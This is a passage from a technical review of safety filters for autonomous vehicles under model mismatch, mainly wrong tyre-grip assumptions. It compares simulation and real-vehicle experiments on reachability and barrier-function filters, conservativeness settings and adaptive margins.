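A car that normally runs 0.4 m from the outer wall hits it after about 0.6 s if it doesn't slow down. After 0.4 s, the car is only 0.2 m from its usual path, and the scans probably still look familiar. If confidence started to fall then, the filter would have about 0.2 s to act. Even full braking would reduce the speed by only about 1 m/s in that time, so switching to the strictest γ would come too late.

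Here the condition would hold only if the model error pushed the car into unfamiliar states. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this happens on a real DonkeyCar, a small car that steers from camera images. They tested it with darkness, blur, biased controls and delayed processing. Reconstruction error alone was enough to detect most of the faults in the car's motion, because the car strayed until its images looked unfamiliar.

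But Mao and colleagues describe this signal as indirect and late. They measured how well the predicted probability of staying safe matched what happened, and their method reduced the average error from 0.184 to 0.116, but this does not show whether the warning came early enough to prevent a crash. They list friction among the changes that could affect a car's motion, but did not test it. A slippery surface may give less warning than biased controls, which affect the car all the time, because low grip shows only when the tyres are near their limit.

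Results from a video game are less encouraging. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew changed how the game Breakout responded to the player's actions, which is the same kind of change as losing grip. An autoencoder scored 0.450 at detecting the change, where guessing would score 0.5. A detector designed to track how actions change the state scored 0.894. Breakout is very different from driving, but the result shows that the effects of actions can change without making the observations look unusual.

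A small fall in confidence might not help much either. Suppose γ rises linearly from 0.08 at zero confidence to 0.55 at full confidence. A confidence score of 0.17 then gives γ = 0.16. In the earlier calculation, a small car approaching a wall at 2.5 m/s on a wet surface hit the wall at roughly 0.7 m/s with that setting. Confidence would have to fall almost to zero before the filter was strict enough.

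The missing experiment, which is simple to run, would test all three filters on the five training tracks at a grip of 0.6, in a simulator whose tyres can saturate, and record γ throughout. If the inference is right, γ will stay high until the car has left its usual path. The controller may still finish many laps because it was trained on these tracks, so the experiment should record its margin at the true grip as well as any crashes. Signals that compare the car's predicted and actual motion may respond to grip more directly than the autoencoder does.

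### How far the results extend

Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary and ask for broader tests in simulation and on real robots. They tested one controller, one type of filter, two fixed settings and one reduced grip level, on three tracks. The paper is recent, and no published replication or follow-up is known.

The study tested only one reduced grip level, so it can't show where either filter starts to fail. The permissive filter might crash even at μ = 0.9, and the strict one might fail at 0.5. The study also tested only two fixed settings, which can't show how lap time and crashes change between them. On a straight approach to a wall, γ = 0.16 delays the first intervention 59% as much as γ = 0.55 does. If lap time changes in proportion, γ = 0.16 would save about 0.6 s of the 1.0 s saved at γ = 0.55, possibly with far fewer than ten crashes.

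The 3% saving may not carry over to a physical car. *ForzaETH Race Stack* (2024) describes a complete software system for F1TENTH racing, including a lightweight simulator slightly modified from the F1TENTH one. The paper warns that this simulator leaves out much of the interaction between tyres and floor. It advises against using simulated racing performance to predict performance on the real car, and recommends the simulator mainly for debugging.

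Copying the settings to another car also requires the filter's time step, which the paper does not give. Evans and colleagues' benchmarks use 25 planning steps per second by default, but Borquez and Fisac may have used a different rate.

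## Tests of model mismatch, from simulation to real vehicles

Borquez and Fisac tested one reduced grip level, in a simulator that probably understates the effects of low grip. Sahin and colleagues (October 2026) used a more realistic tyre model to study many combinations of true and assumed grip, then put their filter in a full-size car. The filter failed when it assumed too much grip, as expected, but also when it assumed too little.

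### One learned function for many roads

An ordinary reachability filter is built for one track and one grip level, and engineers have to recompute it when either changes. Sahin and colleagues trained a single neural network to estimate the value V for a range of conditions. V is positive in states from which the car can still stay on the track.

The network receives the car's state, such as its speed, sideways slip and steering angle, and the left and right edges of the track for the next 254 m, sampled every metre. Because it receives the edges themselves, it can be used on tracks that were not in its training data. It also receives the grip μ, from 0.4 to 2.0, and a disturbance scale from 0 to 1, which sets how large an unexpected rotation or sideways push the filter must allow for. At a scale of 0.5 and a speed of 13 m/s, the filter allows for a sideways velocity error of up to 2.1 m/s.

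At each step, the filter checks 129 candidate commands against the usual barrier condition applied to V. The candidates include the controller's own command, the most extreme commands the car allows, random variations, and a recovery command from a second network trained alongside the first. The filter applies the candidate that passes and is closest to the controller's command, or the recovery command if none passes. Every test used a decay rate of 3 per second in the barrier condition, so the study does not show what a stricter or more permissive rate would do.

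Sahin and colleagues call the function uncertified because a neural network only approximates V, so the car may be unable to stay on the track from some states that the network classifies as safe. Statistical methods can bound this error for one car on one track, but extending them to a continuous range of tracks and grip levels needs further work. The filter therefore has no safety proof, even when the assumed grip is right, and the evidence for it comes from tests.

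### The grid of true and assumed grip

The main simulation used nine grip levels, from 0.52 to 1.32 in steps of 0.10. Sahin and colleagues paired each true grip level with each assumed level and ran 30 trials of each of the 81 combinations. The filter's vehicle model was otherwise the same as the simulator's, so any mismatch came from grip alone.

With the correct grip, the car stayed on the track in all 270 trials. It also did so when the assumed grip was wrong by about 0.10. Violations rose steeply beyond that. The counts below follow from the reported percentages:

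| True grip | Assumed grip | Trials in which the car left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.82, 0.92 or 1.02 | 0 of 30 each |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| 0.92 | 0.62 or 1.22 | Roughly 90% each |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 22 of 30 (73%) |

At a true grip of 0.92, assuming too much grip and assuming too little appeared equally harmful, though 30 trials could have missed a difference. On the more slippery road, where the true grip was 0.72, assuming too much was far worse. Part of the reason may be that an error of 0.20 is proportionally larger when the true grip is lower. Assuming 0.92 on the slippery road overestimates the grip by 28%, compared with 22% for assuming 1.12 on the road with 0.92. This does not explain why assuming too little grip did less damage on the slippery road.

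These results don't establish 0.10 as a safe tolerance. Thirty trials without a failure are too few to rule out occasional failures, and the tests included no errors between 0.10, where no car failed, and 0.20, where two in five did.

A filter's tolerance for model error may also depend on the controller it corrects. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* reports that its filter removed all unsafe episodes in a simulated racing test and kept its advantage under large errors in grip. But the filter was correcting a conventional planner that was unsafe on only 12 of 200 obstacle layouts without it, while Sahin and colleagues had tuned their controller to leave the track every time. When a controller rarely needs correcting, a wrong grip assumption has fewer chances to cause a failure.

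Borquez and Fisac's strict filter completed every lap despite overestimating grip by 0.45, which seems to contradict the grid. A likely reason is the mild loss of grip in their simulator. In the tyre model used for the grid, the limit on sideways force falls as μ falls, and braking lowers it further.

### Why assuming too little grip can fail

In the straight-line stopping examples, assuming low grip was always safe, because the car just stopped early if the road was better than assumed. But in a corner, the car can leave the road on either side. Sahin and colleagues explain that a pessimistic filter intervenes as though grip were low, and that its cautious commands can take the car off the track when the tyres grip better than assumed.

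A simplified example shows how this might happen. Suppose a car is cornering at 10 m/s on a road with a grip of 0.92, but its filter assumes 0.62. If the filter steers hard enough to use all the grip, it predicts a sideways acceleration of 6.1 m/s² and a curve with a 16 m radius. The real car accelerates sideways at 9.0 m/s² and follows a curve with an 11 m radius. After one second, it is about 1.5 m closer to the inside edge than the filter predicted, on a track that extends only 3.4 m either side of its centreline.

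The filter rechecks the car's position many times during that second, but it cannot correct the steering instantly. The study limits the steering rate to 0.6 radians per second, so straightening the wheels from full lock takes 0.9 s.

A pessimistic filter may also treat a safe car as unsafe. At a grip of 0.92, a car can take a corner of 12 m radius at up to 10.4 m/s, but a filter that assumes a grip of 0.72 puts the limit at 9.2 m/s. If the car is doing 10 m/s, there may be no candidate command that passes the filter's check. The filter then applies the recovery command, which always uses extreme inputs.

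Both explanations are inferences from the design. Recording how often the recovery command takes over would show whether the second one matters.

Sahin and colleagues also saw failures with a filter trained for a single grip level, 0.92, rather than many. On tracks from the filter's training set, the car left the track in a third of trials at a true grip of 1.2, and in more than half at 1.6 and 2.0.

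The earlier advice to assume less grip when grip is the main worry holds for braking in a straight line, where extra grip can only help. But if the filter also steers, engineers need to test the lower assumption on good roads as well as bad ones.

### What it costs to cover a range of grip

A filter can guard against a range of grip levels instead of assuming one low value. Sahin and colleagues built a version that evaluates V at grip levels up to 10% above and below the assumed level and uses the lowest result. The filter then acts on the worst grip level in that range for the car's current state.

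The tests measured this tradeoff on 11 tracks that the network had not trained on. The assumed grip was correct, and neither version let the car leave the track.

| Grip | Mean speed, single grip value | Mean speed, ±10% range | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.32 m/s | 5.15 m/s | 3.2% |
| 0.6 | 8.93 m/s | 8.21 m/s | 8.1% |
| 0.92 | 13.07 m/s | 12.66 m/s | 3.1% |
| 1.2 | 14.96 m/s | 14.87 m/s | 0.6% |
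| 1.6 | 16.84 m/s | 16.75 m/s | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 18.91 m/s | 18.61 m/s | 1.6% |

A car's maximum speed through a given corner is proportional to the square root of grip, so 10% less grip means 5.1% less speed. The measured losses at 0.92 and above are smaller than this. At 0.92, the cautious version intervened in slightly fewer steps (72.3% against 74.2%), which is another reason not to use the intervention rate as a measure of caution.

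It is unclear whether the ±10% version gains any robustness by giving up this speed. At a grip of 0.92, its range runs from 0.83 to 1.01, and the filter with a single grip value already tolerated errors of that size without a failure in the grid. The published results for the ±10% version all use the correct grip, so they don't test its robustness to grip errors. A useful test would give both versions an error of 0.20, where the single-value filter began to fail.

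At a grip of 0.92, the car was only 0.09 m/s slower with one network trained for all tracks than with a separate network trained for each test track.

### The same filter in a full-size car

Sahin and colleagues then installed the filter in a full-size electric car on a closed, dry test area. They asked a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor around an oval. The filter kept the car's centre of gravity inside the corridor in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s.

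The car was close to the limit of its tyres, with a 99th percentile acceleration of 0.99 g, including braking and cornering. The filter changed the driver's command in 84% of time steps. Near the edge of the computed safe set, the filter often steered in the opposite direction to the driver.

To create a mismatch, the researchers changed the grip that the filter assumed and kept the road surface the same. The measured grip was 0.92, and they tested assumed values of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00. The car stayed in the corridor with all four. However, these errors were at most 0.12, and the first simulated failures at this grip occurred with assumed values of 0.72 and 1.12, which the researchers did not test on the car. The results therefore agree with the simulation's predictions of success but cannot confirm where failure begins.

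The test of overestimated grip is weaker still. The largest overestimate was 0.08, and some runs reached accelerations higher than a grip of 0.92 should allow. If the actual grip was about 1.0, the assumption of 1.00 was not an overestimate. The assumption of 0.80 may also have been too low by more than 0.12, which would strengthen the result for underestimated grip.

The tests on the car also involved model errors that nobody had introduced on purpose. Sahin and colleagues compared measured accelerations with the vehicle model's predictions and found gaps of up to 3.2 m/s², mostly under hard cornering. The filter handled these errors at this site, which is useful evidence because real model errors rarely consist of a single wrong parameter. But tests on a dry surface do not reproduce wet conditions, where grip can also vary from one metre to the next.

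In a separate test, a conventional racing controller drove ten laps of the oval with each of three versions of the filter. The average lap took 18.4 s with a network trained on the test site's layouts, 18.1 s with one that had never seen them, and 17.9 s with the second network after further training on data from the site. The network's unfamiliarity with the track added little time, but every lap was filtered, so the test does not measure how much filtering slowed the car.

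### A truck that braked later than its model

An earlier experiment shows how a filter can pass in simulation and fail on the road even when grip is unchanged. In 2022, Alan and colleagues tested a barrier-function filter on a class-8 truck, the heaviest US category, without its trailer. They describe this as the first experimental test of their robust method on a road vehicle.

A conventional cruise controller kept the truck behind a leading vehicle at 16 m/s, with a target gap of 25 m. The barrier h was the actual gap minus a minimum safe gap, which depends on both vehicles' speeds and is 21.5 m when both travel at 16 m/s. To repeat the same emergency exactly, the researchers recorded a car braking hard and sent the recording to the truck as if the car were in front of it.

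The standard barrier controller kept h above zero throughout the simulated stop but repeatedly let it fall below zero on the real truck. The filter's model had no delay between commanded and actual acceleration, but the truck's engine and brakes took time to respond. The difference between the two accelerations reached about 4 m/s². If a truck brakes 4 m/s² less than commanded for half a second, it ends up 2 m/s faster than the model predicts. When the researchers added the measured error to their simulation, h fell below zero there too.

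They then redesigned the filter with input-to-state safety, allowing for an error of up to 4.5 m/s². They tested nine pairs of settings, with three runs each. A smaller ε means more caution, and a larger λ makes the caution fade faster away from the edge:

| ε at the edge | λ | Smallest h measured | Added following distance | Guaranteed minimum h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 22.09 m | 25.43 m | −40.5 m |
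| 3 | 0 | 2.99 m | 6.19 m | −151.9 m |
| 4 | 0 | 1.02 m | 4.69 m | −202.5 m |
| 5 | 0 | −0.45 m | 3.54 m | −253.1 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 m | 4.70 m | −4.4 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.78 m | 4.34 m | −7.0 m |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.86 m | 3.07 m | −7.6 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −1.03 m | 2.22 m | −5.6 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.27 m | 2.22 m | −3.8 m |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero. Among these, the smallest increase in following distance was 4.3 m, or 17%. The researchers' featured setting, ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, added 4.7 m, and the most cautious setting doubled the gap. None of them slowed the truck in steady driving, because it still matched the leading vehicle's speed, but the longer gaps took up more road space.

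In these runs, each extra metre of following distance came with about one metre more safety margin, measured by the smallest h. Between the settings that added 6.19 m and 25.43 m, the following distance grew by 19.2 m and the smallest h by 19.1 m. This suggests that the redesigned filter helped mainly by keeping the truck further back before the emergency began. A run with the standard controller and a target gap of 30 m would show whether the new term had any further benefit.

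Reducing caution farther from the edge of the safe set improved the theoretical guarantee but not the measured gaps. The settings ε = 4 with λ = 0 and ε = 0.8 with λ = 0.25 behaved almost identically on the road, but their guaranteed minimums were −202.5 m and −7.0 m, respectively.

Even the best guarantee, that h will stay above −3.8 m, does not rule out a collision, because the minimum safe gap is 2 m when both vehicles have stopped. The setting with that guarantee also had the worst measured result, an h of −1.27 m, but the gap still never fell below 0.7 m.

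The test is limited because Alan and colleagues derived the error bound of 4.5 m/s² from the same braking event that they later used to test the redesign. A heavier load, hot brakes or a different emergency might produce a larger error. They varied the filter's conservativeness over a wide range but did not vary the mismatch between the model and the truck.

### Other filters on real cars

*A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* describes a 2021 test on a 1:28-scale car, on a track 0.80 m wide. The filter used a realistic tyre model and planned 60 steps (0.75 s) ahead. Each planned trajectory had to end in a set of states from which the car could keep following the centreline.

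In the first experiment, a person with a joystick deliberately missed corners and swerved towards the walls, and the filter kept the car on the track. In the second, the filter guarded a neural network while it learned to imitate an expert controller on the physical car. The filter intervened often in the first round of training and made almost no major corrections a few rounds later. It intervened less because the network had learned to drive better, not because the filter had become more permissive.

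The researchers varied neither the filter's conservativeness nor the mismatch. They implemented the track limits as "soft" constraints, which the filter may break at a penalty if it finds no other solution, so it always returns a command, but that command may take the car over the track's edge. The successful laps are therefore evidence about this car and track, and the proof does not fully cover them.

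Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, took the opposite approach to Sahin and colleagues by proving their neural network correct, but for a much simpler model of a one-tenth-scale RoboRacer car (the platform formerly called F1TENTH). The model has four variables: the car's sideways and heading errors relative to its planned path, and the free space on its left and right. It does not include speed or grip.

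The proof still depends on grip, because it assumes that the car can follow the commanded curves. The fallback controller may add a curve of about 3.2 m radius to the planned path. At 5 m/s, that curve alone requires a sideways acceleration of 7.8 m/s², but tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.6 can supply only 5.9 m/s².

Clement and colleagues first tested the filter in a detailed simulator with a steering delay of 0.11 s, random obstacles and disturbed measurements. A conventional path-following controller collided in all five runs without the filter and in none of the five with it. Five runs are too few to estimate the filtered controller's failure rate well, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

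The fallback controller drove by itself in another five runs and collided in four. This is surprising because the controller is proven to keep the car safe from any state in the certified set. Either the car started or drifted outside that set, or the simulator differed from the simple model. The filter also brakes when the car leaves the set, and this braking, which the proof does not cover, may have prevented some collisions.

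The researchers then used the same network on a physical car, which avoided six obstacles on a new track. They did not vary the filter's conservativeness. The disturbances in simulation were a form of model mismatch, but the researchers did not increase them in steps, so the results do not show how much error the filter tolerates.

In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested a learned reachability filter on another full-size car. To train the network with less data, they concentrated on trajectories that only just stay on the track. These lie on the boundary of the safe set, which random samples rarely reach.

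A human driver raced the car around an oval with corners of 12 m radius, and the car stayed within the road edges. The filter slowed it from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the corners. Cornering at 9.7 m/s along the centreline requires a sideways acceleration of about 0.8 g. In a simulation of one corner without the filter, the driver's commands took the car off the outside of the road.

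The filter's decay rate can be changed without retraining the network, but Dallas and colleagues reported the road test at only one value, 0.1, and did not vary the grip. Their simulations are a reason for caution about a single successful session, because longer training reduced the failure rate only to 8%.

### Human, conventional and learned controllers

Most of these tests did not filter a learned controller. In several, the filter was a neural network, but a person or a conventional algorithm was driving.

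| Test | What drove the vehicle | Conservativeness varied? | Mismatch varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahin and colleagues, simulation | Conventional controller | Only through the assumed grip | Yes, 81 combinations of grip |
| Sahin and colleagues, full-size car | Professional driver, conventional controller | Only through the assumed grip | Yes, four assumed grips on one dry surface |
| *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, simulation | Conventional planner | No | Yes, large errors in grip |
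| Alan and colleagues, truck | Conventional cruise controller | Yes, nine settings | No, one real braking delay |
| *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, 1:28-scale car | Human, neural network | No | No |
| Clement and colleagues, simulation and 1:10-scale car | Conventional path follower | No | Random disturbances only |
| Dallas and colleagues, full-size car | Human driver | No | No |

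Within the verified envelope, the choice of driver should not matter, because a valid filter must handle any command. A professional driver who is trying to leave the track may be a harder test than most neural networks.

Outside the envelope, the controller matters both for how often it takes the car to places where the filter's errors count and for how it behaves after a correction. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* points out that whenever a filter intervenes, it pushes the car away from the situations in a network's training data. A human driver can recognise what has happened and adapt, but a network with fixed weights may respond with another bad command when the car has little room left.

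Training can reduce this problem. In the 1:28-scale experiment, the network drove with the filter on, and the expert controller then supplied the right action for every state visited, including those just after a correction. A network trained without a filter has not learned how to act after a correction, so an engineer who adds a filter later should test the two together.

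## Adjusting the margin while the car drives

A fixed margin must cover the worst conditions an engineer expects, so most of the time it is larger than the car needs. A filter can instead change its margin during the drive, based on a signal of how far the real car may depart from the model. Borquez and Fisac took this signal from the learned controller's confidence, and Sahin and colleagues gave their filter a grip value. Other methods use the car's speed and path, the uncertainty of its position, estimates of its physical parameters, past prediction errors or a count of recent bad steps. With any of these methods, a late or wrong signal can leave the car with less room than a fixed margin would.

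### Speed and curvature

Lyu and Liu (2026), in *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization*, calculate the margin from two quantities the planner already has. Their planner uses a kinematic model, but real tyres need time to build up sideways force, so at higher speeds the car drifts towards the outside of a bend. The planner therefore narrows the lane on each side by

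margin = a · v² · |κ|,

where κ is the curvature of the path (1 divided by its radius) and a is a constant for a given car and planning horizon. In a simulated bend of 67 m radius at 15 m/s, the car drifted 1.04 m in 1.5 s, and the formula with a = 0.404 reserved 1.36 m. For a 200 m radius at 12 m/s, it reserves only 0.29 m.

Lyu and Liu compared the variable margin with a fixed margin of 1.94 m at 20 combinations of speed and curvature. Both margins covered the drift every time. The unused room averaged 1.19 m with the fixed margin and 0.19 m with the variable one. They base their claim of 84% less waste on this difference.

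That figure is favourable to the method, because Lyu and Liu set *a* to the smallest value that covers the drift in those same 20 cases. They also derive a value of 0.625 from the car's parameters alone. With that value, the unused room would average about 0.69 m if the curvatures were evenly spaced, or 42% less than with the same fixed margin.

The car in those simulations also drove for 1.5 s without correcting its steering. With a controller that replanned every 0.05 s, the drift shrank to a few centimetres and the variable margin averaged 3.8 cm, 34% less than a fixed margin of 5.8 cm. The car stayed in its lane in all nine cases even with no margin, so these cases do not show whether the variable margin prevents violations.

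The formula's guarantee holds only while tyre force grows in proportion to slip, which according to Lyu and Liu is true up to about 0.4 g of sideways acceleration. It also assumes a top speed and no steering lag. The formula does not include grip, so the margin is the same on ice as on dry road. At 18 m/s, the 67 m bend requires 4.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration, but tyres with a grip of 0.25 supply only 2.5 m/s². This shortfall alone would carry the car about 2.7 m outwards in 1.5 s, which is more than the 1.96 m margin.

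### Uncertainty about position

A robot that locates itself with a camera and motion sensors can become less certain of its position as it moves. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, adjust a barrier-function filter to match. They add two terms to the barrier condition:

rate of change of h ≥ −c·h + r₁·s + r₂²·s².

As in input-to-state safety, s measures how strongly the control input affects h, and c is the continuous-time decay rate. The filter chooses r₁ and r₂ again at every step:

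1. It samples 100 states that the robot might really be in, given the error bound that the position estimator reports.
2. For each candidate pair of r₁ and r₂, it calculates the command it would give in each sampled state, and finds the largest difference σ from the command at the estimated state.
3. It keeps the pair that makes (σ − r₁)/(2r₂) smallest, counting the result as zero if r₁ is at least σ.

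If r₁ is at least as large as the true worst-case difference in the command, h stays at or above zero. Otherwise, h can fall no lower than −(σ − r₁)²/(4c·r₂²). In practice the guarantee is weaker, because 100 samples may miss the worst case. The error bound on the real robot was also a 95% confidence interval, so some errors can fall outside it.

Daş and colleagues tested the filter on a tracked robot that had to pass two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. With both robustness terms set to zero, the robot fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 s, and the researchers stopped the trial. Fixed terms kept the robot safe but made it deviate from its reference path for 35.8 s. The online method also kept it safe and reduced the time spent deviating to 16.6 s.

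Another version made the terms depend only on h, as in the tunable method of Alan and colleagues. This version was safe in simulation, where the bound on the position error was constant, but violated the safety limit on the robot, where the uncertainty changed over time. It added caution near the edge regardless of how large the position error had become. The paper reports one result per controller, so it does not show how often each would fail.

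The online method depends on an accurate error bound. When Daş and colleagues simulated perfect position estimates, both terms dropped to their minimum of 0.0001. If an estimator reported almost no uncertainty while its position was wrong, the filter would reduce the terms just as far, close to the setting at which the robot fell. The calculation also takes about 13 ms of each 20 ms step, so a slower computer could fail to finish in time.

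### Estimated vehicle parameters

A filter can also learn the numbers its model lacks, such as air drag. Most methods estimate these separately from the barrier condition, so a temporary error in the estimate can occur just when the car is near the edge. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, combines the two. The estimate changes at a rate of

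G · (E + P − ψ / (h·(1 + h))),

and the method keeps it within known bounds. G sets the learning speed, and E moves the estimate towards values that explain the measured accelerations. P comes from the controller's goal of reaching a target state, and ψ measures how strongly the unknown parameters affect h.

The last term moves the drag estimate in the direction that lowers the filter's prediction of h. The factor 1/(h·(1 + h)) is 0.5 at h = 1 and about 9 at h = 0.1, so near the edge the drag estimate becomes more conservative even if the measurements have not changed.

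Kamaldar proves that h stays positive for any constant parameters within the known bounds, even if the estimates never become accurate. The proof defines an energy that becomes infinite at the edge of the certified set. Under the update rule, this energy can grow by only a finite amount in finite time, so the car never reaches the edge. In a cruise-control simulation, the car stayed safe even though the drag estimate did not converge, because the car drove at nearly constant speed. The estimate is therefore not a reliable measurement of drag.

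The distance from the edge, h, can still become very small. If the energy never exceeds a bound s, h stays above 1/(eˢ − 1). A worse starting estimate raises s. If h is in metres, raising s from 3 to 5 reduces this lower bound from 5 cm to 7 mm.

This method suits drag or a steady headwind, but not ice. In its model, the unknown parameters add to the car's acceleration and the effect of the brakes and steering is known, but loss of grip changes that effect. The proof also places no limit on the control, as with input-to-state safety. Kamaldar assumes constant parameters and leaves slowly changing ones to future work.

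### The filter's own prediction errors

Another approach compares the filter's predictions with what happened, without identifying the cause of any difference. Adaptive conformal inference, which Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply to learned filters, adjusts an allowance for error until errors exceed it at a chosen average rate. A simple version for a margin is

next margin = current margin + η · (miss − p).

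Here miss is 1 if the latest prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, p is the target miss rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With p = 1% and η = 0.5 m, each miss widens the margin by 49.5 cm, and each step without a miss narrows it by 0.5 cm.

Adding up the updates over N steps gives the guarantee:

average miss rate = p + (final margin − initial margin) / (η·N).

If the prediction errors are bounded, so is the margin, and the last term approaches zero as N grows. The result holds for any pattern of errors. For example, if the margin grows by 2 m over a minute with 50 checks per second, the average miss rate is 1.13%.

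A margin that is adequate on average can still be too small at a particular moment. During a quiet stretch, the margin shrinks by 25 cm per second until ordinary errors begin to exceed it, so the car may reach a hazard with a small margin. If the error then jumps from 0.2 m to 3 m, a margin of 0.2 m needs six misses to catch up. Six misses take only 0.12 s, but a filter that predicts the car's position one second ahead has to wait a second to check the prediction, and at 20 m/s the car travels 20 m in that time.

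Lyu and Liu observed a similar lag with a margin updated from the car's recent tracking errors. In their hardest case, the margin peaked at 4.1 cm but the car drifted 5.3 cm, and only the spare width of the lane prevented a violation. This margin averaged 1.8 cm, less than half that of the speed-and-curvature method, so a comparison based on average margin would have favoured it even though it reacted too late.

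### A budget for bad steps

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) switches between two filters based on how many recent steps went badly. The relaxed filter treats the measured positions as exact and may violate its barrier condition at a penalty. The conservative filter accounts for many possible positions and limits the average loss in the worst 5% of them.

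A monitor measures how far each step exceeds the basic barrier condition. A step is bad if this surplus is below a threshold δ, and the monitor counts the bad steps among the last five. With the quality trigger, the conservative filter takes over as soon as the count reaches one. The feasibility trigger also requires the relaxed filter's solver to report that it found no solution.

The guarantee allows one bad step in five if the other four make up for it. With Chang and colleagues' settings, each good step has a surplus of at least δ, and a bad step may fall short by up to 3.8δ. If h is not negative at the start of the five steps, it is not negative at the end, though it could fall about 8 cm below zero in between when δ is 1.

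The monitor cannot ensure that the steps after a switch will be good. Chang and colleagues note that once no available command can bring the vehicle back, changing filters cannot help. The feasibility trigger can also miss cases where bad steps exceed the budget, because the solver can keep returning solutions.

They tested the method in simulation with three pedestrians, whose positions were uncertain by up to 5 m in each direction. These are the results from 300 trials:

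| Filter | Successful trials | Smallest distance to a pedestrian | Deviation from path | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22 ms |
| Conservative only | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56 ms |
| Feasibility trigger | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24 ms |
| Quality trigger | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 26 ms |

A trial succeeded if the vehicle stayed more than 2.8 m from every pedestrian. The other columns average only the successful trials, so they leave out the relaxed filter's worst drives.

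In a separate comparison across all the pedestrian scenarios, the conservative filter ran in less than 3% of steps, so using it occasionally achieved most of the safety benefit. If each method drove 300 trials, the quality trigger failed in about 12 and the feasibility trigger in about 18, compared with 6 for the conservative filter alone. The difference between 12 and 6 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 18 and 6 probably isn't. The vehicle model was kinematic, so the trials did not test loss of grip.

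Raising the threshold δ permits a larger shortfall in a bad step, though an engineer could mistake the change for a stricter setting because more steps count as bad. Increasing δ from 0.1 to 2 raised the permitted shortfall from 0.38 to 7.6. With the quality trigger, it also raised the conservative filter's share of steps from 2.6% to 2.9%. The success rate fell from 98% to 96%, which could be chance, but there is no sign that the higher threshold made the vehicle safer.

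### A grip estimate that changes on the ice

In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when correct information arrives late. Their simulated car drives at 10 m/s on a three-lane highway with a grip of 1.0. One or two obstacles stand on a patch of black ice with a grip of 0.25. The filters receive the new grip value only once the car is on the ice. The main controller ignores obstacles, so only the filter works to avoid them.

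Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s reaches ice 12 m before an obstacle. A filter that assumes dry road, with a grip of 1.0, calculates that the car needs 5.1 m to stop and has 6.9 m to spare. When the grip estimate changes, the stopping distance becomes 20.4 m, which is 8.4 m more than the car has. Even if the car brakes fully as soon as it reaches the ice, it hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s.

The new estimate is correct, but the car can no longer use the dry road behind it. Full braking over the last 2.1 m before the ice would have slowed the car to 7.7 m/s, from which it could stop in the remaining 12 m. Those 2.1 m of dry road were worth 8.4 m of ice, because the tyres could brake four times as hard there. The warning had to come at least 0.2 s before the ice, perhaps from a vehicle ahead. Without one, the car would have to approach at 7.7 m/s or less on every stretch that might hide such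 a patch. (Kim and colleagues' car brakes only with its rear wheels, so its real stopping distances are longer than in this example.)

Kim and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of filter and fallback. The table gives the share in which the car crashed or the filter found no valid command:

| Filter | Braking | Left lane change | Right lane change | All fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
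| Model Predictive Shielding | 78% | 73% | 80% | – |
| Gatekeeper | 78% | 76% | 82% | – |
| Backup barrier function | 62% | 34% | 35% | – |
| Barrier from one simulated fallback | 78% | 30% | 14% | – |
| Several backup barriers, smallest correction | – | – | – | 0% |
| Policy library, smallest correction | – | – | – | 34% |
| Policy library, widest choice of commands | – | – | – | 0% |

Every filter with a single fallback failed in at least 14% of trials, although the fallbacks had been valid for the original road. In one example, a car whose only fallback was a left lane change spun after entering the ice.

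At every step, the policy library simulates four options for 3 s each: braking, changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right, and continuing with the main controller. Among the options that stay safe in simulation, it selects the one that leaves the widest range of permitted commands. It then applies the command in that range closest to the main controller's.

Having several fallbacks helps because some need less road than others. At 10 m/s on the ice, the car needs 20.4 m to stop but only about 12.8 m to move 2 m sideways, ignoring the time to turn the wheels. The filter can choose the shorter manoeuvre from the library, though this does not recover the lost distance.

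The selection rule also affected the failure rate. With the same fallbacks and grip information, the library failed in 34% of trials when it instead selected the option requiring the smallest immediate correction. Kim and colleagues suggest that small corrections delay an evasive manoeuvre until the car has too few options. The method with several backup barriers also selected the smallest correction and had no failures, so the rule does not always cause failures. But that method is too slow for a controller that updates every 50 ms, because it took 494 ms per step, compared with 6 ms for the library.

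No failures in 100 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The tests also went no faster than 10 m/s, which is slow for a highway. The library's guarantee covers only the simulated 3 s, and only if the current model is right. A lasting guarantee requires certified fallbacks and unchanging dynamics, but the ice changes the dynamics. If no option passes, the filter applies the one with the largest predicted margin, which is not guaranteed to work.

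### Checks before changing settings at runtime

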